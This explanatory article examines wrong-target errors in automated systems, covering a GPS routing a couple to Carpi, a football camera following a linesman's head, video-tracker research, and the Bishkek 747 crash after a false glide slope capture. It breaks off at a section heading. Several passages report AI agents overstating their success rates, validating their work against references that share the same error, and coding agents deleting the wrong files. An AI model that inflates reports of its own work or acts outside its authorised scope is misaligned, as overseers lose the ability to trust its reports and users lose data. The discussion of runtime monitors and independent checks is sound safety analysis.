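# Deployed autonomous systems that silently pursue the wrong target

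## What it means for a system to pursue the wrong target

Many automated systems select a target and then act on it. A navigation unit selects a place and plans a route there. A camera selects an object and turns to keep it in view. An AI agent, which is an AI model that uses software tools over many steps to carry out a task, selects a file or an account and changes it. Such systems can act very skillfully on the wrong target, and sometimes nobody notices until the consequences appear.

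In July 2009 a Swedish couple driving from Venice to Capri, an island in the Gulf of Naples, ended up in Carpi, an industrial town in northern Italy some 400 miles from Capri. Fox News' *GPS typo leads couple 400 miles off course* reports that they had misspelled the name on their GPS unit, while The Local's *GPS mix up sends Swedish couple on impromptu Italian odessy* (2009) attributes the mistake to the unit itself. At Carpi's tourist office they asked for the Blue Grotto, a sea cave on Capri, and the staff thought they might mean a restaurant. A town spokesman said the couple had not wondered why they crossed no bridge and took no boat on their way to an island.

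A *target* is the object, place or quantity that a system's users want it to act on or pursue, which for the couple was Capri. The *proxy* is what the system selects and pursues in place of the target, which in their case was Carpi. The two usually coincide, as when a driver types "Rome" and is directed to Rome. A *wrong-target error* occurs when a system competently pursues a proxy that differs from the target. It is also a *silent error* if, while it lasts, the system gives its users no warning that they could reasonably be expected to understand.

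Engineers sometimes use "silent" for a system that delivers no output at all. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls this a "silent failure", and calls wrong output with no warning an "unsignaled failure". Wrong-target errors are silent in the second sense, because the system keeps producing output that looks fine.

### Breakdowns, poor skill and wrong targets

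The GPS unit that sent the couple to Carpi instead of Capri was working, and it planned a usable route to the wrong town. In a breakdown, such as a dead screen, the system stops working and the driver can see that it has. A unit with poor skill would have headed for Capri but taken bad roads and arrived late. Avižienis and colleagues allow for the couple's kind of failure when they note that a service can comply with its written specification and still fail its users, who may find out only from the consequences.

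Machine-learning researchers make a similar distinction. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a game-playing agent that learned by trial and error in levels where a coin was always in the same position. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still got through the levels competently but headed for the wrong position. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) sets two conditions. The system must have the abilities that the intended goal requires, which rules out mere incompetence, and its behaviour must fit some other goal and not the intended one. Both papers concern systems that learned their behaviour and then met a new situation. "Wrong-target error" is a wider term because a system that has learned nothing, such as a GPS unit, can also make one.

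The distinction affects what counts as a repair. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a planner with two parts, one that predicts what each action will lead to and one that scores the predicted outcomes. Better predictions fix clumsy actions, but if the scoring is biased, they also help the planner pursue the wrong goal more competently. For example, live traffic data would have helped the Swedish couple reach Carpi sooner, but they wanted to go to Capri.

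### Three ways to lose a target

A system that looks for an object can instead choose a *distractor*, an object that resembles the target closely enough that the system mistakes one for the other. For example, a football camera followed a linesman's head instead of the ball.

A system can measure accurately and still pursue the wrong quantity. This happens when its designers want something hard to measure, such as how ill a patient is, and instead give it something easier to measure that usually rises and falls with it, such as the cost of the patient's care.

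A system can pursue the wrong target when a name or pointer, such as a place name, file path or phone number, refers to something other than what the user has in mind. 9to5Mac reports that in 2025 a senior US official, Mike Waltz, tried to add a colleague to a private chat about military strikes by picking his name on his phone, but added a journalist because the phone had the journalist's number under that name. According to heise online's *US journalist allegedly in secret group chat thanks to iOS function*, the colleague had pasted an email signature containing the number into a text message, and the phone had suggested adding the number to the colleague's entry. The Carpi case is another example. For an AI agent, a wrong pointer can lead outside its *scope*, the set of things its users have authorised it to act on, and coding agents have deleted the wrong files.

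### Four stages

Every case raises the same questions in the same order.

1. Choosing the target. What evidence did the system use to settle on one thing and not another? In the Italian case it was a typed name.
2. Pursuing it. What did the system do about its choice, and how well? The unit guided the couple all the way into town.
3. Checking it. What did the system signal, and which checks ran? A *runtime monitor* is a check that runs while the system is operating and can warn, block or stop it. Neither news outlet reports any warning from the GPS unit. The missing sea was evidence enough, but nobody used it.
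4. Handing over to a person. A *handoff* is the passing of a decision or of control from the system to a person, and it can fail if that person lacks the information, the time or the authority to act. The couple's trip involved no handoff by the unit. They asked somebody for directions and the error came out.

Measuring fault detection, replanning and recovery together can hide differences between agents. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted faults in the software tools that AI agents were using and recorded separately whether each agent noticed, whether it changed its plan and whether it still finished the task. Models that reason at length before acting noticed faults less often than related models that do not, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their plans more often, by 10.4 points. Both groups recovered at about the same rate, so a study that measured only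 success would have missed these differences.

### What a confidence score measures

An *uncertainty signal* is any output that tells users or other software how sure the system is, such as a score, a flag or a question. People tend to read a high score as "this is probably the right thing". What the score measures is how well the chosen thing fits the system's own criterion, which is a narrower matter. The chance that the choice is right breaks down as follows:

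P(right) = P(fits) × P(right | fits) + P(does not fit) × P(right | does not fit)

A good confidence score estimates P(fits) but carries no information about P(right | fits), the chance that something that meets the criterion is also what the user wants. If the couple typed "Carpi", their entry matched the stored name exactly, and P(fits) was practically 1. If one in ten people who type "Carpi" want the island, the match is wrong for a tenth of them, but the score is the same for everyone.

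Research on visual tracking, where software follows one object through a video, has many examples of systems following the wrong target. *Robust Instance Tracking via Uncertainty Flow* (2020) shows a person running across another person in the background while the tracker's appearance score is high for both. A high score can even cause the error. *Learning Target Candidate Association to Keep Track of What Not to Track* (2021) reports a failure in which the tracker correctly detected that its target had vanished, but then switched to the remaining distractor because it scored so high. The tracker stayed with the distractor after the real target came back into view.

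Sometimes a system has evidence of a rival target, but its final score leaves that evidence out. SAM2, a model from Meta that outlines objects in video, produces three candidate outlines for each frame and keeps the one it rates best. *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (2025) found that in the frames before a failure, the rival object, or distractor, already appeared in the two rejected outlines. Disagreement among the candidates can therefore reveal a problem that the top score misses. This probably helps less when the system uses the wrong quantity, since a system that ranks patients by cost when it should rank them by illness produces no illness ranking to compare.

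Agents also estimate their own chances of success poorly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents how likely they were to succeed. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Asking the agents to look for bugs brought their estimates closest to the truth.

### Why an independent check sees more than a repeat

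Measurement science has a name for an error that repetition cannot remove. The international vocabulary of the standards committee JCGM defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that stays constant, or varies predictably, when somebody repeats the measurement. Each reading is then:

reading = true value + systematic error + random error

Averaging many readings reduces random error but leaves systematic error unchanged. Repeated readings share the same systematic error, so close agreement between them is no evidence that it is small. Detecting it requires a reading with a different systematic error. For the same reason, an *independent check* on a system's target must use evidence the system did not use when it chose that target. In the Carpi case, looking out of the car window for the sea would have been an independent check, but typing "Carpi" again would not have been.

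It is easy to mistake two checks for independent ones when they share an assumption. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a program that compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit and counted the objects on which they disagreed about whether the object was still in orbit. The program computed the count twice, once with Python code that read the source files and once with database queries over a graph of more than two million entries. Both methods gave 932, but the best later figure was 220. Both used the same list of status codes that meant "gone" and treated almost every other code as "still in orbit", although some of those codes, such as the one for docking, only mark the end of a phase of flight. For example, the spacecraft Gemini 8 docked with another vehicle and later landed. One catalogue recorded the docking and the other recorded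 the landing, so the program counted this as a disagreement.

The two routes could not have disagreed about a code on any input. The catalogue's own documentation exposed the mistake. The first correction, 261, was also wrong, and this was found only through a file of object histories that the program had never opened. Rovai also asked three AI models to write an independent second route, and 72 of their 75 attempts reproduced the faulty count. Of the 30 attempts whose prompts included the catalogue's definitions of the codes, 29 still failed. These results concern one program and one family of mistakes, so they do not show how often such checks fail elsewhere.

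AI agents that test their own work have the same problem. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 agent runs whose finished programs failed an outside benchmark. In 71 of them (28.5%), the agent had checked its program against reference calculations that contained the same error or untested assumption. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that giving the tests to a second agent helps only if that agent does not inherit the first one's misreading, for instance by reading its code. Two agents built on the same model may share the misreading anyway because of their training. When two models are wrong in the same way, their agreement makes them look correct. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tries to detect this problem.

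Outside evidence can reveal errors that an agent's reasoning misses. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software-engineering agents missed the error when reasoning in 76% of cases, yet solved 72% of their tasks because failing tests and error messages exposed it. Such evidence can also take little effort to get. In one test scenario in *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a user needed captions for a film that was playing on a television. Most agents turned captions on in the iPhone's settings, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash first checked where the film was playing and then turned them on for the right device.

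A check can miss real errors and can also flag sound work, so a single figure does not describe it. *Sensitivity* is the share of real errors that the check flags. *Specificity* is the share of sound cases that it lets through. A *false alarm* is a warning when nothing is wrong. In the notation of the Merck Veterinary Manual's *Calculating Test Sensitivity and Specificity*, sensitivity is a/(a + c) and specificity is d/(b + d), where a is the number of errors flagged, b the number of false alarms, c the number of errors missed and d the number of sound cases passed. If a check flags cases that score above a threshold, lowering the threshold catches more errors but also causes more false alarms.

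In Kraishan's experiment, agents built on six older or smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, treated a result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error. When it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent, they did so in 58.8% of trials. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no planted fault. Some of those reports concerned genuine errors in the test environment, so the false-alarm rate was lower than 26.8%, but the figure suggests that the agents would have made some of the reports in the 58.8% even without the planted fault. A line in the prompt telling the agents to check each result made no difference.

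### Which errors get into the record

Each case in the following sections had real consequences and left both a documented account and a record of what the checks did. Selecting cases this way favours errors that somebody noticed, so they can show how a wrong-target error unfolds but not how often such errors occur. Errors that got past every check are the least likely to be included. Two of the agent cases come from a developer's internal use or testing rather than a released product.

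Public collections of AI incidents have the same bias. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), an incident enters a database only if someone detects the harm, recognises it as an AI failure, records it and reports it, and the report is then picked up and falls within the database's remit. Sudden, dramatic events reported in English tend to be included, while slow and diffuse harm mostly is not. A silent error can be missed at the start because nobody detects it. Reliance on the press also skews the data towards large, English-speaking AI companies, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges of its own data. Even in aviation, which has international rules for investigating accidents, only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report, according to figures in *The FlightFinder Occurrence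 Corpus* (2026).

Measuring what a reporting system misses is rarely possible, because it requires a second list of events from another source. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) had such a list for hospitals from an earlier review. Its report *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* checked whether the hospitals' systems had captured the harm identified in that review. Of 266 events, 49% were absent, and in 46% of the missed events staff had not considered what happened to be harm, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

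The nearest equivalent for AI chatbots comes from *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), in which an AI model labeled 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model marked 62,557 as failures of some kind, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. One common type, which Potts and Sudhof call the silent mismatch, is a wrong-target error in which the answer serves a different goal from the user's but is plausible enough that neither the user nor the chatbot flags it. The 79% figure is high partly because the conversations were short, and a user who sends only one message has little chance to object. Among longer conversations, the share was 50%. When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four newer models, the failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%, though most of the remaining failures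 were still invisible.

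## A football camera that followed a linesman's head

On 24 October 2020 the Scottish football club Inverness Caledonian Thistle played Ayr United at home. Covid rules kept supporters out of the stadium, so they could watch only on a live stream, which was open to season-ticket holders and anyone who paid £10. An automatic camera system from Pixellot was supposed to follow the ball, but at times it followed the bald head of a linesman, John McCrossan, who was running the touchline in bright sun.

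Popular retellings exaggerate what happened. Stahie (2020), in *AI-Controlled Camera Follows Bald Referee's Head Instead of the Ball*, wrote that the camera tracked the linesman "for the entire match", and an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, describes "90 minutes of head watching". According to the local report, the Inverness Courier's *Inverness Caley Thistle fans puzzled after unmanned camera followed linesman's head*, viewers missed only some of the action, including the build-up to Ayr's goal. STV News' *Camera confuses linesman's bald head for ball during match* (2020) also describes the tracking as intermittent. It is unclear how much play was lost. One fan complained of seeing the ball for only half the match, while the league admitted to "a few brief instances of wandering cameras". The video that spread online was a compilation,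 which makes separate episodes look continuous.

The people watching noticed the error. The commentator told viewers that the camera was mistaking the linesman's head for the ball, and he apologised. PetaPixel's *AI Tracking Camera Mistakes Referee's Bald Head for a Soccer Ball* (2020) reproduces a viewer's post about the apology from the same day. None of these reports mentions a warning from the system or anyone taking control of the camera. Pixellot told The Verge, for *AI camera operator repeatedly confuses bald head for soccer ball* (2020), that it had produced about 50,000 games in a month with no staff at the venues, and the commentator apparently had no way to correct the camera himself.

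Pixellot told The Verge that the camera made the mistake because the head looked like the ball and the camera angle made it appear to be inside the pitch, and that the ball's yellow color added to the confusion. The company said it fixed the problem shortly after the game, and that this was one game among the 50,000. That count of one probably covers only reported problems. More than 1,600 people watched the Inverness stream, but a camera at a youth match with a dozen viewers could make the same mistake without anyone complaining.

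### How a ball-following camera works

Pixellot's *Can Robotic Cameras Replace Human Camera Operators?* (2022) describes a system in which fixed wide-angle cameras film the whole pitch. Software joins their images into a panorama and broadcasts a moving rectangle cut from it. If the Inverness system worked this way, no camera physically turned towards the linesman. Some of the article's details may not apply to the 2020 system, and it does not explain how the software ranks possible balls. A patent application, *Method and System for Automatic Television Production* (2017), describes a similar system in more detail, as a five-step process.

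1. Detect. The software searches each frame for objects that could be the ball. Pixellot's software also detects players and the state of play, such as a free kick.
2. Score. Each candidate gets a number for how much it resembles a ball. This is how trackers generally work, and it is an inference that Pixellot's does too.
3. Link. The software connects candidates across frames into a path. In the patent application, it estimates how likely the ball is to be at a given place in view of its earlier path. If it loses the ball, it estimates a region from the last known location. Whether the Inverness system did the same is also an inference.
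4. Smooth. The software evens out the path so that the picture does not jerk. Pixellot's system makes its decisions with a five-second delay, so it can use later frames when it chooses what to show now.
5. Crop. The software cuts out the part of the panorama around the smoothed path and broadcasts it.

Simple geometry explains how a head on the touchline can appear to be on the pitch. Suppose a camera is H metres above the ground and d metres from the near touchline, measured horizontally, and a linesman's head is h metres above that line. The line of sight through the head reaches the ground at a distance of

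d × H / (H − h)

With invented dimensions of H = 10, d = 15 and h = 1.8, this is 18.3 metres, so the head lines up with grass 3.3 metres inside the pitch. A rule that ignores everything outside the touchline would not exclude it. A second camera elsewhere in the ground would provide an independent check, because two directions are enough to locate an object in three dimensions, as the patent application notes for the ball. The software could then tell that the "ball" was staying at head height above the touchline.

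The five-second delay is a weaker safeguard. Pixellot gives the example of a spare ball beside the pitch, which a camera may follow when a player hides the match ball. The delay gives the software time to work out that the spare ball is not in play and correct the picture before viewers see it. But this works only if those five seconds contain evidence that the camera is following the wrong object. A spare ball often lies still, but a linesman runs up and down with the play, so his movement is less likely to reveal the mistake.

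### How a tracker gets stuck on a distractor

Suppose, using invented scores, that a ball in clear view scores 0.90 for resemblance to a ball, a ball half hidden behind a player scores 0.55, and a bright round head scores 0.80. A tracker that always chose the highest score would jump to the head when the player half hid the ball, and jump back as soon as the ball was in clear view again.

Most trackers also favour continuity, because a real ball does not jump across the pitch between frames. Suppose the candidate nearest to the last chosen position gets a bonus of 0.20.

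| Moment | Ball | Head | Camera follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball in clear view | 0.90 + 0.20 = 1.10 | 0.80 | Ball |
| Player half hides the ball | 0.55 + 0.20 = 0.75 | 0.80 | Head |
| Ball in clear view again | 0.90 | 0.80 + 0.20 = 1.00 | Head |
| Linesman moves into shade | 0.90 | 0.65 + 0.20 = 0.85 | Ball |

When the ball comes back into view, it looks more like a ball than the head does, but the camera stays on the head because the bonus now applies there. It returns to the ball only when the head looks less like one. A tracker like this would follow the head intermittently, as the Inverness camera did.

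A larger bonus does not solve the problem. With a bonus of 0.30, the half-hidden ball would score 0.85 and the camera would stay on it. But if a player hid the ball completely, the camera would switch to the head, which would then score 1.10. The ball's score of 0.90 would be too low to bring the camera back, even after the linesman had moved into the shade.

Smoothing does not help much either. It removes a jump that lasts a frame or two, but if the tracker stays on the head for several seconds, the result is a steady, well-framed picture of the linesman.

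### What a tracker can signal

One possible uncertainty signal is the gap between the best candidate and the runner-up. Many trackers slide a learned template of the target over part of the image and map how well each position matches. Similar objects appear as separate peaks in this map. *Efficient Multi-level Correlating for Visual Tracking* (2018) divides each peak's height by that of the highest peak and re-examines the peaks whose ratio exceeds a threshold.

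A high ratio means there is a serious rival, but it does not show which of the two is the target. In the invented example, the ratio is 0.80/0.90, or 0.89, when the camera is correctly on the ball. When the camera switches to the head, the ratio falls to 0.55/0.80, or 0.69, so the signal looks more reassuring when the camera is wrong. If a player hides the ball completely, there is no rival and the tracking appears certain.

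Another signal is the peak-to-sidelobe ratio, which measures how far the highest peak stands out from the rest of the map:

PSR = (g_max − μ_sl) / σ_sl

Here g_max is the height of the peak, and μ_sl and σ_sl are the mean and standard deviation of the "sidelobe", the part of the map outside an 11 × 11 pixel window around the peak. *Visual Object Tracking using Adaptive Correlation Filters* (Bolme, Beveridge and colleagues, 2010) reports that the ratio is usually between 20 and 60 in normal tracking, and that a drop to about 7 indicates that something is hiding the object or that the tracker has lost it. The tracker can then stop updating its template and wait. On the paper's seven test videos, the ratio was low whenever one of the better trackers drifted or failed. Most of those failures happened because the target turned away from the camera, though, which is a different problem from following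 a look-alike.

A look-alike can also produce a sharp peak. In an invented map of 64 × 64 pixels, the head has a peak of 0.80 and the background has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02, so the ratio is (0.80 − 0.05)/0.02 = 37.5. If the half-hidden ball adds a second peak of 0.55 with a typical width (a standard deviation of two pixels), the ratio falls to about 22, which is still in the normal range. Once the search area has moved with the head and no longer includes the ball, the ratio returns to 37.5.

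The template also changes. Bolme and colleagues' tracker gives each new frame a weight of 0.125 in a running average and multiplies the weight of everything learned earlier by 0.875. After 25 frames on the head, which is one second of ordinary video, what the tracker learned from the ball has a weight of 0.875^25, or about 3.5%. By then the ratio measures how clearly the head stands out from its surroundings, so a high value is no evidence that the tracker is on the ball.

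A tracker can also signal that it has lost the target. Meta's SAM2 does this by returning an empty outline. This could be useful for a football stream, because the software could show a wide view of the pitch until the tracker found the ball again.

A distractor can stop a tracker from reporting that it has lost its target. Suppose the tracker reports a loss whenever its best candidate scores below 0.60. The half-hidden ball, at 0.55, would trigger a report on its own, but not if the linesman's head were also in view and scored 0.80. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would rule out the head, but the tracker would then report a loss every time a player partly blocked the ball. *Rethinking Generic Object Tracking Toward Human-Level Perceptual Intelligence* (2026) shows a failure of this kind, in which a tracker follows the wrong object while its target is hidden. Ideally, the tracker would detect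 that its target was hidden and would not adapt to the other object.

### Research on distractors

SAM2 finds its target in a new frame by comparing the frame with a small memory. The memory holds the first frame, in which the user outlined the target, and the six most recent frames with SAM2's own outlines. If one of those outlines is wrong, SAM2 still uses it to find the target in the next frame, so an error gets harder to correct the longer it lasts.

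*Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* changes which frames SAM2 keeps in memory. Half of the memory still holds recent frames, while the other half holds the first frame and frames in which the tracker was still on the target with a distractor nearby, so that the model has examples of the two together. Before a failure, the distractor often appears in the outlines that SAM2 rejects. The method therefore draws one box around the chosen outline and another around the chosen and rejected outlines together. It saves the frame if tracking has been steady and the first box has less than 70% of the area of the second.

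The test set, DiDi, contains 180 videos chosen for their many distractors. The newer version, SAM2.1, tracked the target successfully in 88.7% of frames, and the new memory raised this to 94.4%, halving the share of failures. An overall quality score rose from 0.649 to 0.694, and the model needed no retraining. Without the steadiness condition, the score was 0.644, slightly worse than plain SAM2.1, because a badly drawn outline can look like a distractor and the method then stores the mistake.

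Trackers with better memory can still switch to look-alikes, because a record of what the target looked like may fit another object just as well. *SAM3Dual* (2026), a competition entry that builds on Meta's later model SAM 3, still makes this mistake, especially when the target disappears and comes back somewhere else.

Another approach adds a separate model to check the tracker. *When Trackers Fail* (2026), by Bundele, Agrawal and colleagues, presents Dual-Agent, in which a vision-language model (one that interprets images and text together) compares the object being tracked with earlier views of the target. If it finds a mismatch, a second model searches for the target again. However, Dual-Agent skips the check when SAM 3's confidence is high, so it can miss a switch to a distractor in those cases.

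The same group's next system, VIGIL, addresses this weakness. Bundele, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence-Driven Failure Diagnosis and Recovery for Video Object Segmentation* that SAM 3's confidence can stay high after it has switched to another object. VIGIL therefore combines seven measurements and waits for evidence of trouble to build up over several frames. One measurement runs the tracker backwards, using its current memory to look for the target in the first frame, where the right answer is known. A tracker that has moved to a look-alike will often fail this test.

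When enough evidence has built up, a vision-language model examines enlarged parts of the frame and compares them with the original target. On SA-V, one of the test sets, VIGIL inspected 86% of the failures that lasted at least a second, while the same number of inspections at random moments would have reached 72%. Only 44% of its inspections took place during a failure, and the rest were false alarms. The next table gives tracking accuracy from 0 to 100, calculated by averaging one score for how well the outlines overlap with the correct ones and another for how closely their edges match.

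| Test set | SAM 3 alone | With Dual-Agent | With VIGIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SA-V | 84.4 | 81.7 | 85.6 |
| LVOS v2 | 88.2 | 89.4 | 89.8 |
| SeCVOS | 74.2 | 76.9 | 79.5 |
| Cut-VOS | 72.9 | 72.7 | 75.8 |

Dual-Agent made SAM 3 worse on two of the four sets because its harmful corrections outweighed its helpful ones. VIGIL avoids this by changing the tracker's choice only when the checking model is at least 90% confident that the choice is wrong. When Bundele and colleagues removed that requirement, VIGIL's score on SA-V fell to 81.3, which is also lower than SAM 3's score on its own.

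Near-identical objects are still difficult to tell apart. In the hardest identity tests, the checking model saw two objects of the same kind, and the wrong one was closer to the original target in position or size. To pass, the model had to pick each object correctly when shown an example of it, which it did 58.4% of the time. Radiotherapy staff have similar difficulty with adjacent vertebrae.

VIGIL needs only half a second of later video, much less than the five-second delay that Pixellot describes. But it starts from a target that somebody has outlined, and an unattended football camera would need a substitute for that outline, such as a photograph of that day's ball. A photograph might have been enough to rule out the linesman's head, but it would not distinguish the match ball from an identical spare. For that, the software needs evidence beyond the ball's appearance, such as where the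 players are. *Hybrid Robotic Virtual Pan Tilt Zoom Cameras for Autonomous Event Recording* (2013) describes a camera that follows the average position of the players instead of the ball.

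## Autopilots that followed a false landing signal

Pilots who cannot see the runway usually land using the instrument landing system (ILS), a set of radio transmitters on the ground. The localizer guides the aircraft left or right onto the line of the runway, and the glide slope guides it up or down onto a path that normally rises from the runway at 3 degrees. An autopilot can follow both signals to touchdown. For vertical guidance, its target is the 3-degree path and its proxy is the equal strength of two radio tones at the aircraft, which also occurs in places far from the path.

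On 16 January 2017, a Boeing 747 freighter approaching Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, picked up a false glide slope at about 9 degrees. Its autopilot then flew a steady descent over the entire runway, and the plane crashed among houses, killing 39 people.

### How a glide slope produces false paths

The Flight Safety Foundation's *Erroneous ILS Indications Pose Risk of Controlled Flight Into Terrain* (2002) explains how the landing signal works. Antennas beside the runway transmit two tones, at 90 and 150 hertz. The 90 Hz tone is stronger above the correct descent path, where the cockpit instrument shows "fly down", and the 150 Hz tone is stronger below it, where the instrument shows "fly up". On the path, the tones are equally strong and the needle is centred. The receiver only compares the tones, so it does not measure the aircraft's height or distance from the runway.

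Glide slope antennas fill a large region with overlapping waves, rather than sending out the narrow beam many pilots picture. Some waves travel straight to the aircraft, while others bounce off the ground first. The direct and reflected waves reinforce each other at some angles and cancel at others. This creates a path at 3 degrees, and the same pattern repeats at steeper angles.

The mathematics is short for one standard design, the "null reference" system, if the ground is perfectly flat. It has two antennas, one twice as high as the other. The lower one transmits a carrier with both tones at equal strength. The upper one transmits a steering signal that strengthens one tone and weakens the other. At an angle of θ degrees above the ground, the carrier's strength is proportional to sin(30θ) and the steering signal's to sin(60θ). The receiver responds to their ratio:

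sin(60θ) / sin(30θ) = 2 cos(30θ)

A positive value means "fly up" and a negative value means "fly down". The value is positive below 3 degrees, negative between 3 and 9 degrees, and positive again above 9 degrees. It is zero at 3 and 9 degrees. At 6 degrees both signals vanish, so the receiver has nothing to measure and the instrument shows a warning flag. At 9 degrees the needle is centred and no flag appears.

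An aircraft that drifts above the 3-degree path gets "fly down", which brings it back, but one that drifts above the 9-degree path gets "fly up", which takes it further away. An autopilot can therefore reach the 9-degree balance point but cannot settle on it.

Nelson Spohnheimer, an engineer at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told the Flight Safety Foundation in 2002, "I cannot imagine a pilot being fooled by a glideslope false course". He said pilots would notice a 9-degree descent because the plane would lose about 2,000 feet a minute. At Bishkek the autopilot picked up the 9-degree signal but didn't fly a 9-degree descent, so the pilots didn't have most of that warning.

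### The crash at Bishkek

The 747 belonged to a cargo service of the Turkish company ACT Airlines and was due to refuel at Bishkek on its way from Hong Kong to Istanbul. In the freezing fog, pilots could expect to see 300 to 400 metres along the runway, which was within the limits for the approach. The captain planned an automatic landing. He said in his briefing that the crew would "go around" (abandon the landing and climb away) if the aircraft strayed from the ILS signal below 1,000 feet.

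The trouble began because the aircraft was too high. According to the Interstate Aviation Committee's *Final Report on Results of the Air Accident Investigation*, completed in February 2020, the crew wanted to descend 12,000 feet between two waypoints 27 nautical miles apart. The airline's standard descent would have lost about 9,000 feet over that distance. The crew did not use the speedbrakes at first and let the aircraft accelerate, so it stayed too high. The captain blamed the air traffic controllers, although their instructions were correct.

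The timeline below uses Coordinated Universal Time, six hours behind local time. The start of the runway is 2,055 feet above sea level.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 01:11:18 | The aircraft passes the second waypoint at 9,200 feet above sea level. The captain had expected to be at 6,000. |
| 01:13:36 | The first officer remarks that they may end up high. The captain does not reply. |
| 01:15:25 | The aircraft levels off at 3,400 feet, 2.5 nautical miles from the runway and far above the true glide slope. |
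| 01:15:52 | The autopilot captures the false slope (starts to steer by it) 1.15 nautical miles from the runway, and begins to descend. |
| 01:15:58 | A green "LAND 3" label appears. |
| 01:16:07 | About 1,000 feet above the ground, an amber autopilot caution appears and four beeps sound. |
| 01:16:18 | The label changes to "LAND 2". Both pilots acknowledge it. |
| 01:16:49 to 01:16:57 | From a height of 300 feet, a recorded voice calls "glideslope" five times. |
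| 01:17:04 | The aircraft crosses the far end of the runway at about 110 feet. |
| 01:17:07 | The first officer has called "minimums", the height at which they must see the runway or leave. The captain sees nothing and orders a go-around. |
| 01:17:09 | At 60 feet the autopilot starts to level off for touchdown. Half a second later, at 58 feet, the crew press the go-around button. |

About three seconds later, the wheels touched the ground some 930 metres beyond the runway. The aircraft hit a concrete barrier and then the houses behind it. The crash killed all four people on board and 35 residents, and injured another 36 residents.

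Almost immediately after capture, the autopilot's software detected that it could not follow the signal. Boeing had designed it to tolerate short interruptions, so it disregarded the glide slope and held a descent of about 3 degrees using the aircraft's inertial sensors, which track motion without an outside signal. It would keep descending at that angle until a usable signal returned or the pilots intervened.

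A 3-degree descent leads to the runway only if it starts in the right place. This one started about 1,345 feet above runway level, and an aircraft descending at 3 degrees needs about 4.2 nautical miles to lose that much height. The runway began 1.15 nautical miles ahead, so the 3-degree line reached the ground about 3 nautical miles (well over 5 kilometres) beyond the start of the runway. The aircraft actually descended a little more steeply at first, briefly reaching 1,425 feet a minute, and hit the ground somewhat sooner. From the amber caution to the end of the runway, it descended at an average of only about 940 feet a minute. The Flight Safety Foundation recommends a limit of 1,000 for a stable approach, so the descent would have felt normal.

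### What the investigators concluded

The Interstate Aviation Committee attributed the accident to the crew's failure to track the aircraft's position relative to the glide slope during an automatic approach at night in poor visibility, and their resulting failure to go around in time.

Most of the twelve contributing factors also concern the crew: a poor briefing, stress, the failure to correct the excess height, missed checks at reference points and on the map display, alerts they did not act on, and a late go-around. One concerns the tower controllers, whose job instructions did not require them to watch for aircraft far from the normal approach. The tower controller had a screen that could show radar data, but he was not trained or authorised to use it that way.

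The remaining factors were that the aircraft captured the false slope, continued on the inertial path with a green landing label showing, and gave no red warning. The Committee recommended that Boeing and the FAA consider a better capture algorithm with a red warning for false captures. It also recommended that they consider changing the autopilot's logic so that it would not keep descending on an inertial path that could not end in the landing zone. The distance and height at capture were enough to determine that this path could not end there.

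The FAA answered that certification, including test flights, had shown that the aircraft met every applicable requirement, and that it saw no reason to change the logic. The equipment had worked as designed and had given the crew visual and audible cautions. The Committee replied that a descent past the runway in fog, with a green label on the display, could not be considered safe. US rules require that an autopilot cannot create a hazardous deviation if the pilot starts to correct it within a "reasonable period of time". Boeing could not tell the investigators how long that was in this situation.

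### Green labels and amber cautions

"LAND 3" means that the automatic landing system has triple redundancy and can survive a fault. The label indicates how reliable the equipment is, so it was accurate while all three autopilots were healthy, but it did not show that the aircraft was in the wrong place. "LAND 2" means there is less redundancy, and the airline's procedures allowed the crew to continue with it. The pilots read out both labels as they appeared.

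The amber caution was much more relevant to the problem. When it appeared, a line also crossed out the glide slope label, and the bars that show pilots where to point the nose disappeared. But this happened 15 seconds after the capture, because Boeing had built in a delay to avoid false alarms, since most interference with an ILS signal is brief. For nine of those 15 seconds, the crew had the green label and no caution. No document available to the crew or the airline included the delay's exact length.

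Boeing's documents also gave conflicting instructions for responding to the caution. The flight crew training manual called for no immediate action unless the autopilot behaved erratically. A separate training manual and the airline's procedures told pilots to go around unless they could see the runway. By convention, an amber alert means that pilots may need to act later, and a red one means that they must act now. On the Sukhoi RRJ-95, a Russian airliner, losing the glide slope in the same circumstances triggers a red "APPROACH LOST" warning.

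The Committee thought a red warning might have broken the crew's fixation on landing, which is plausible but weakly supported. The pilots did not react to five spoken "glideslope" alerts, even though the captain had named such a deviation as a reason to go around. He had also told the first officer to look outside while he watched the instruments, which broke the airline's rules for low visibility. This left one tired person supervising the automation, a task that drivers of partly automated cars also do badly.

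Another runtime monitor, the system that warns of approaching ground, gave no warning. Several of its alerts switch off when the wheels and flaps are down for landing, and others switch off near a runway, where an aircraft is supposed to be close to the ground. One remaining alert could have worked beyond the runway's end, but it needed the dangerous conditions to last more than a second, and the aircraft was in the alert zone for less than that.

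### Comparing distance with height

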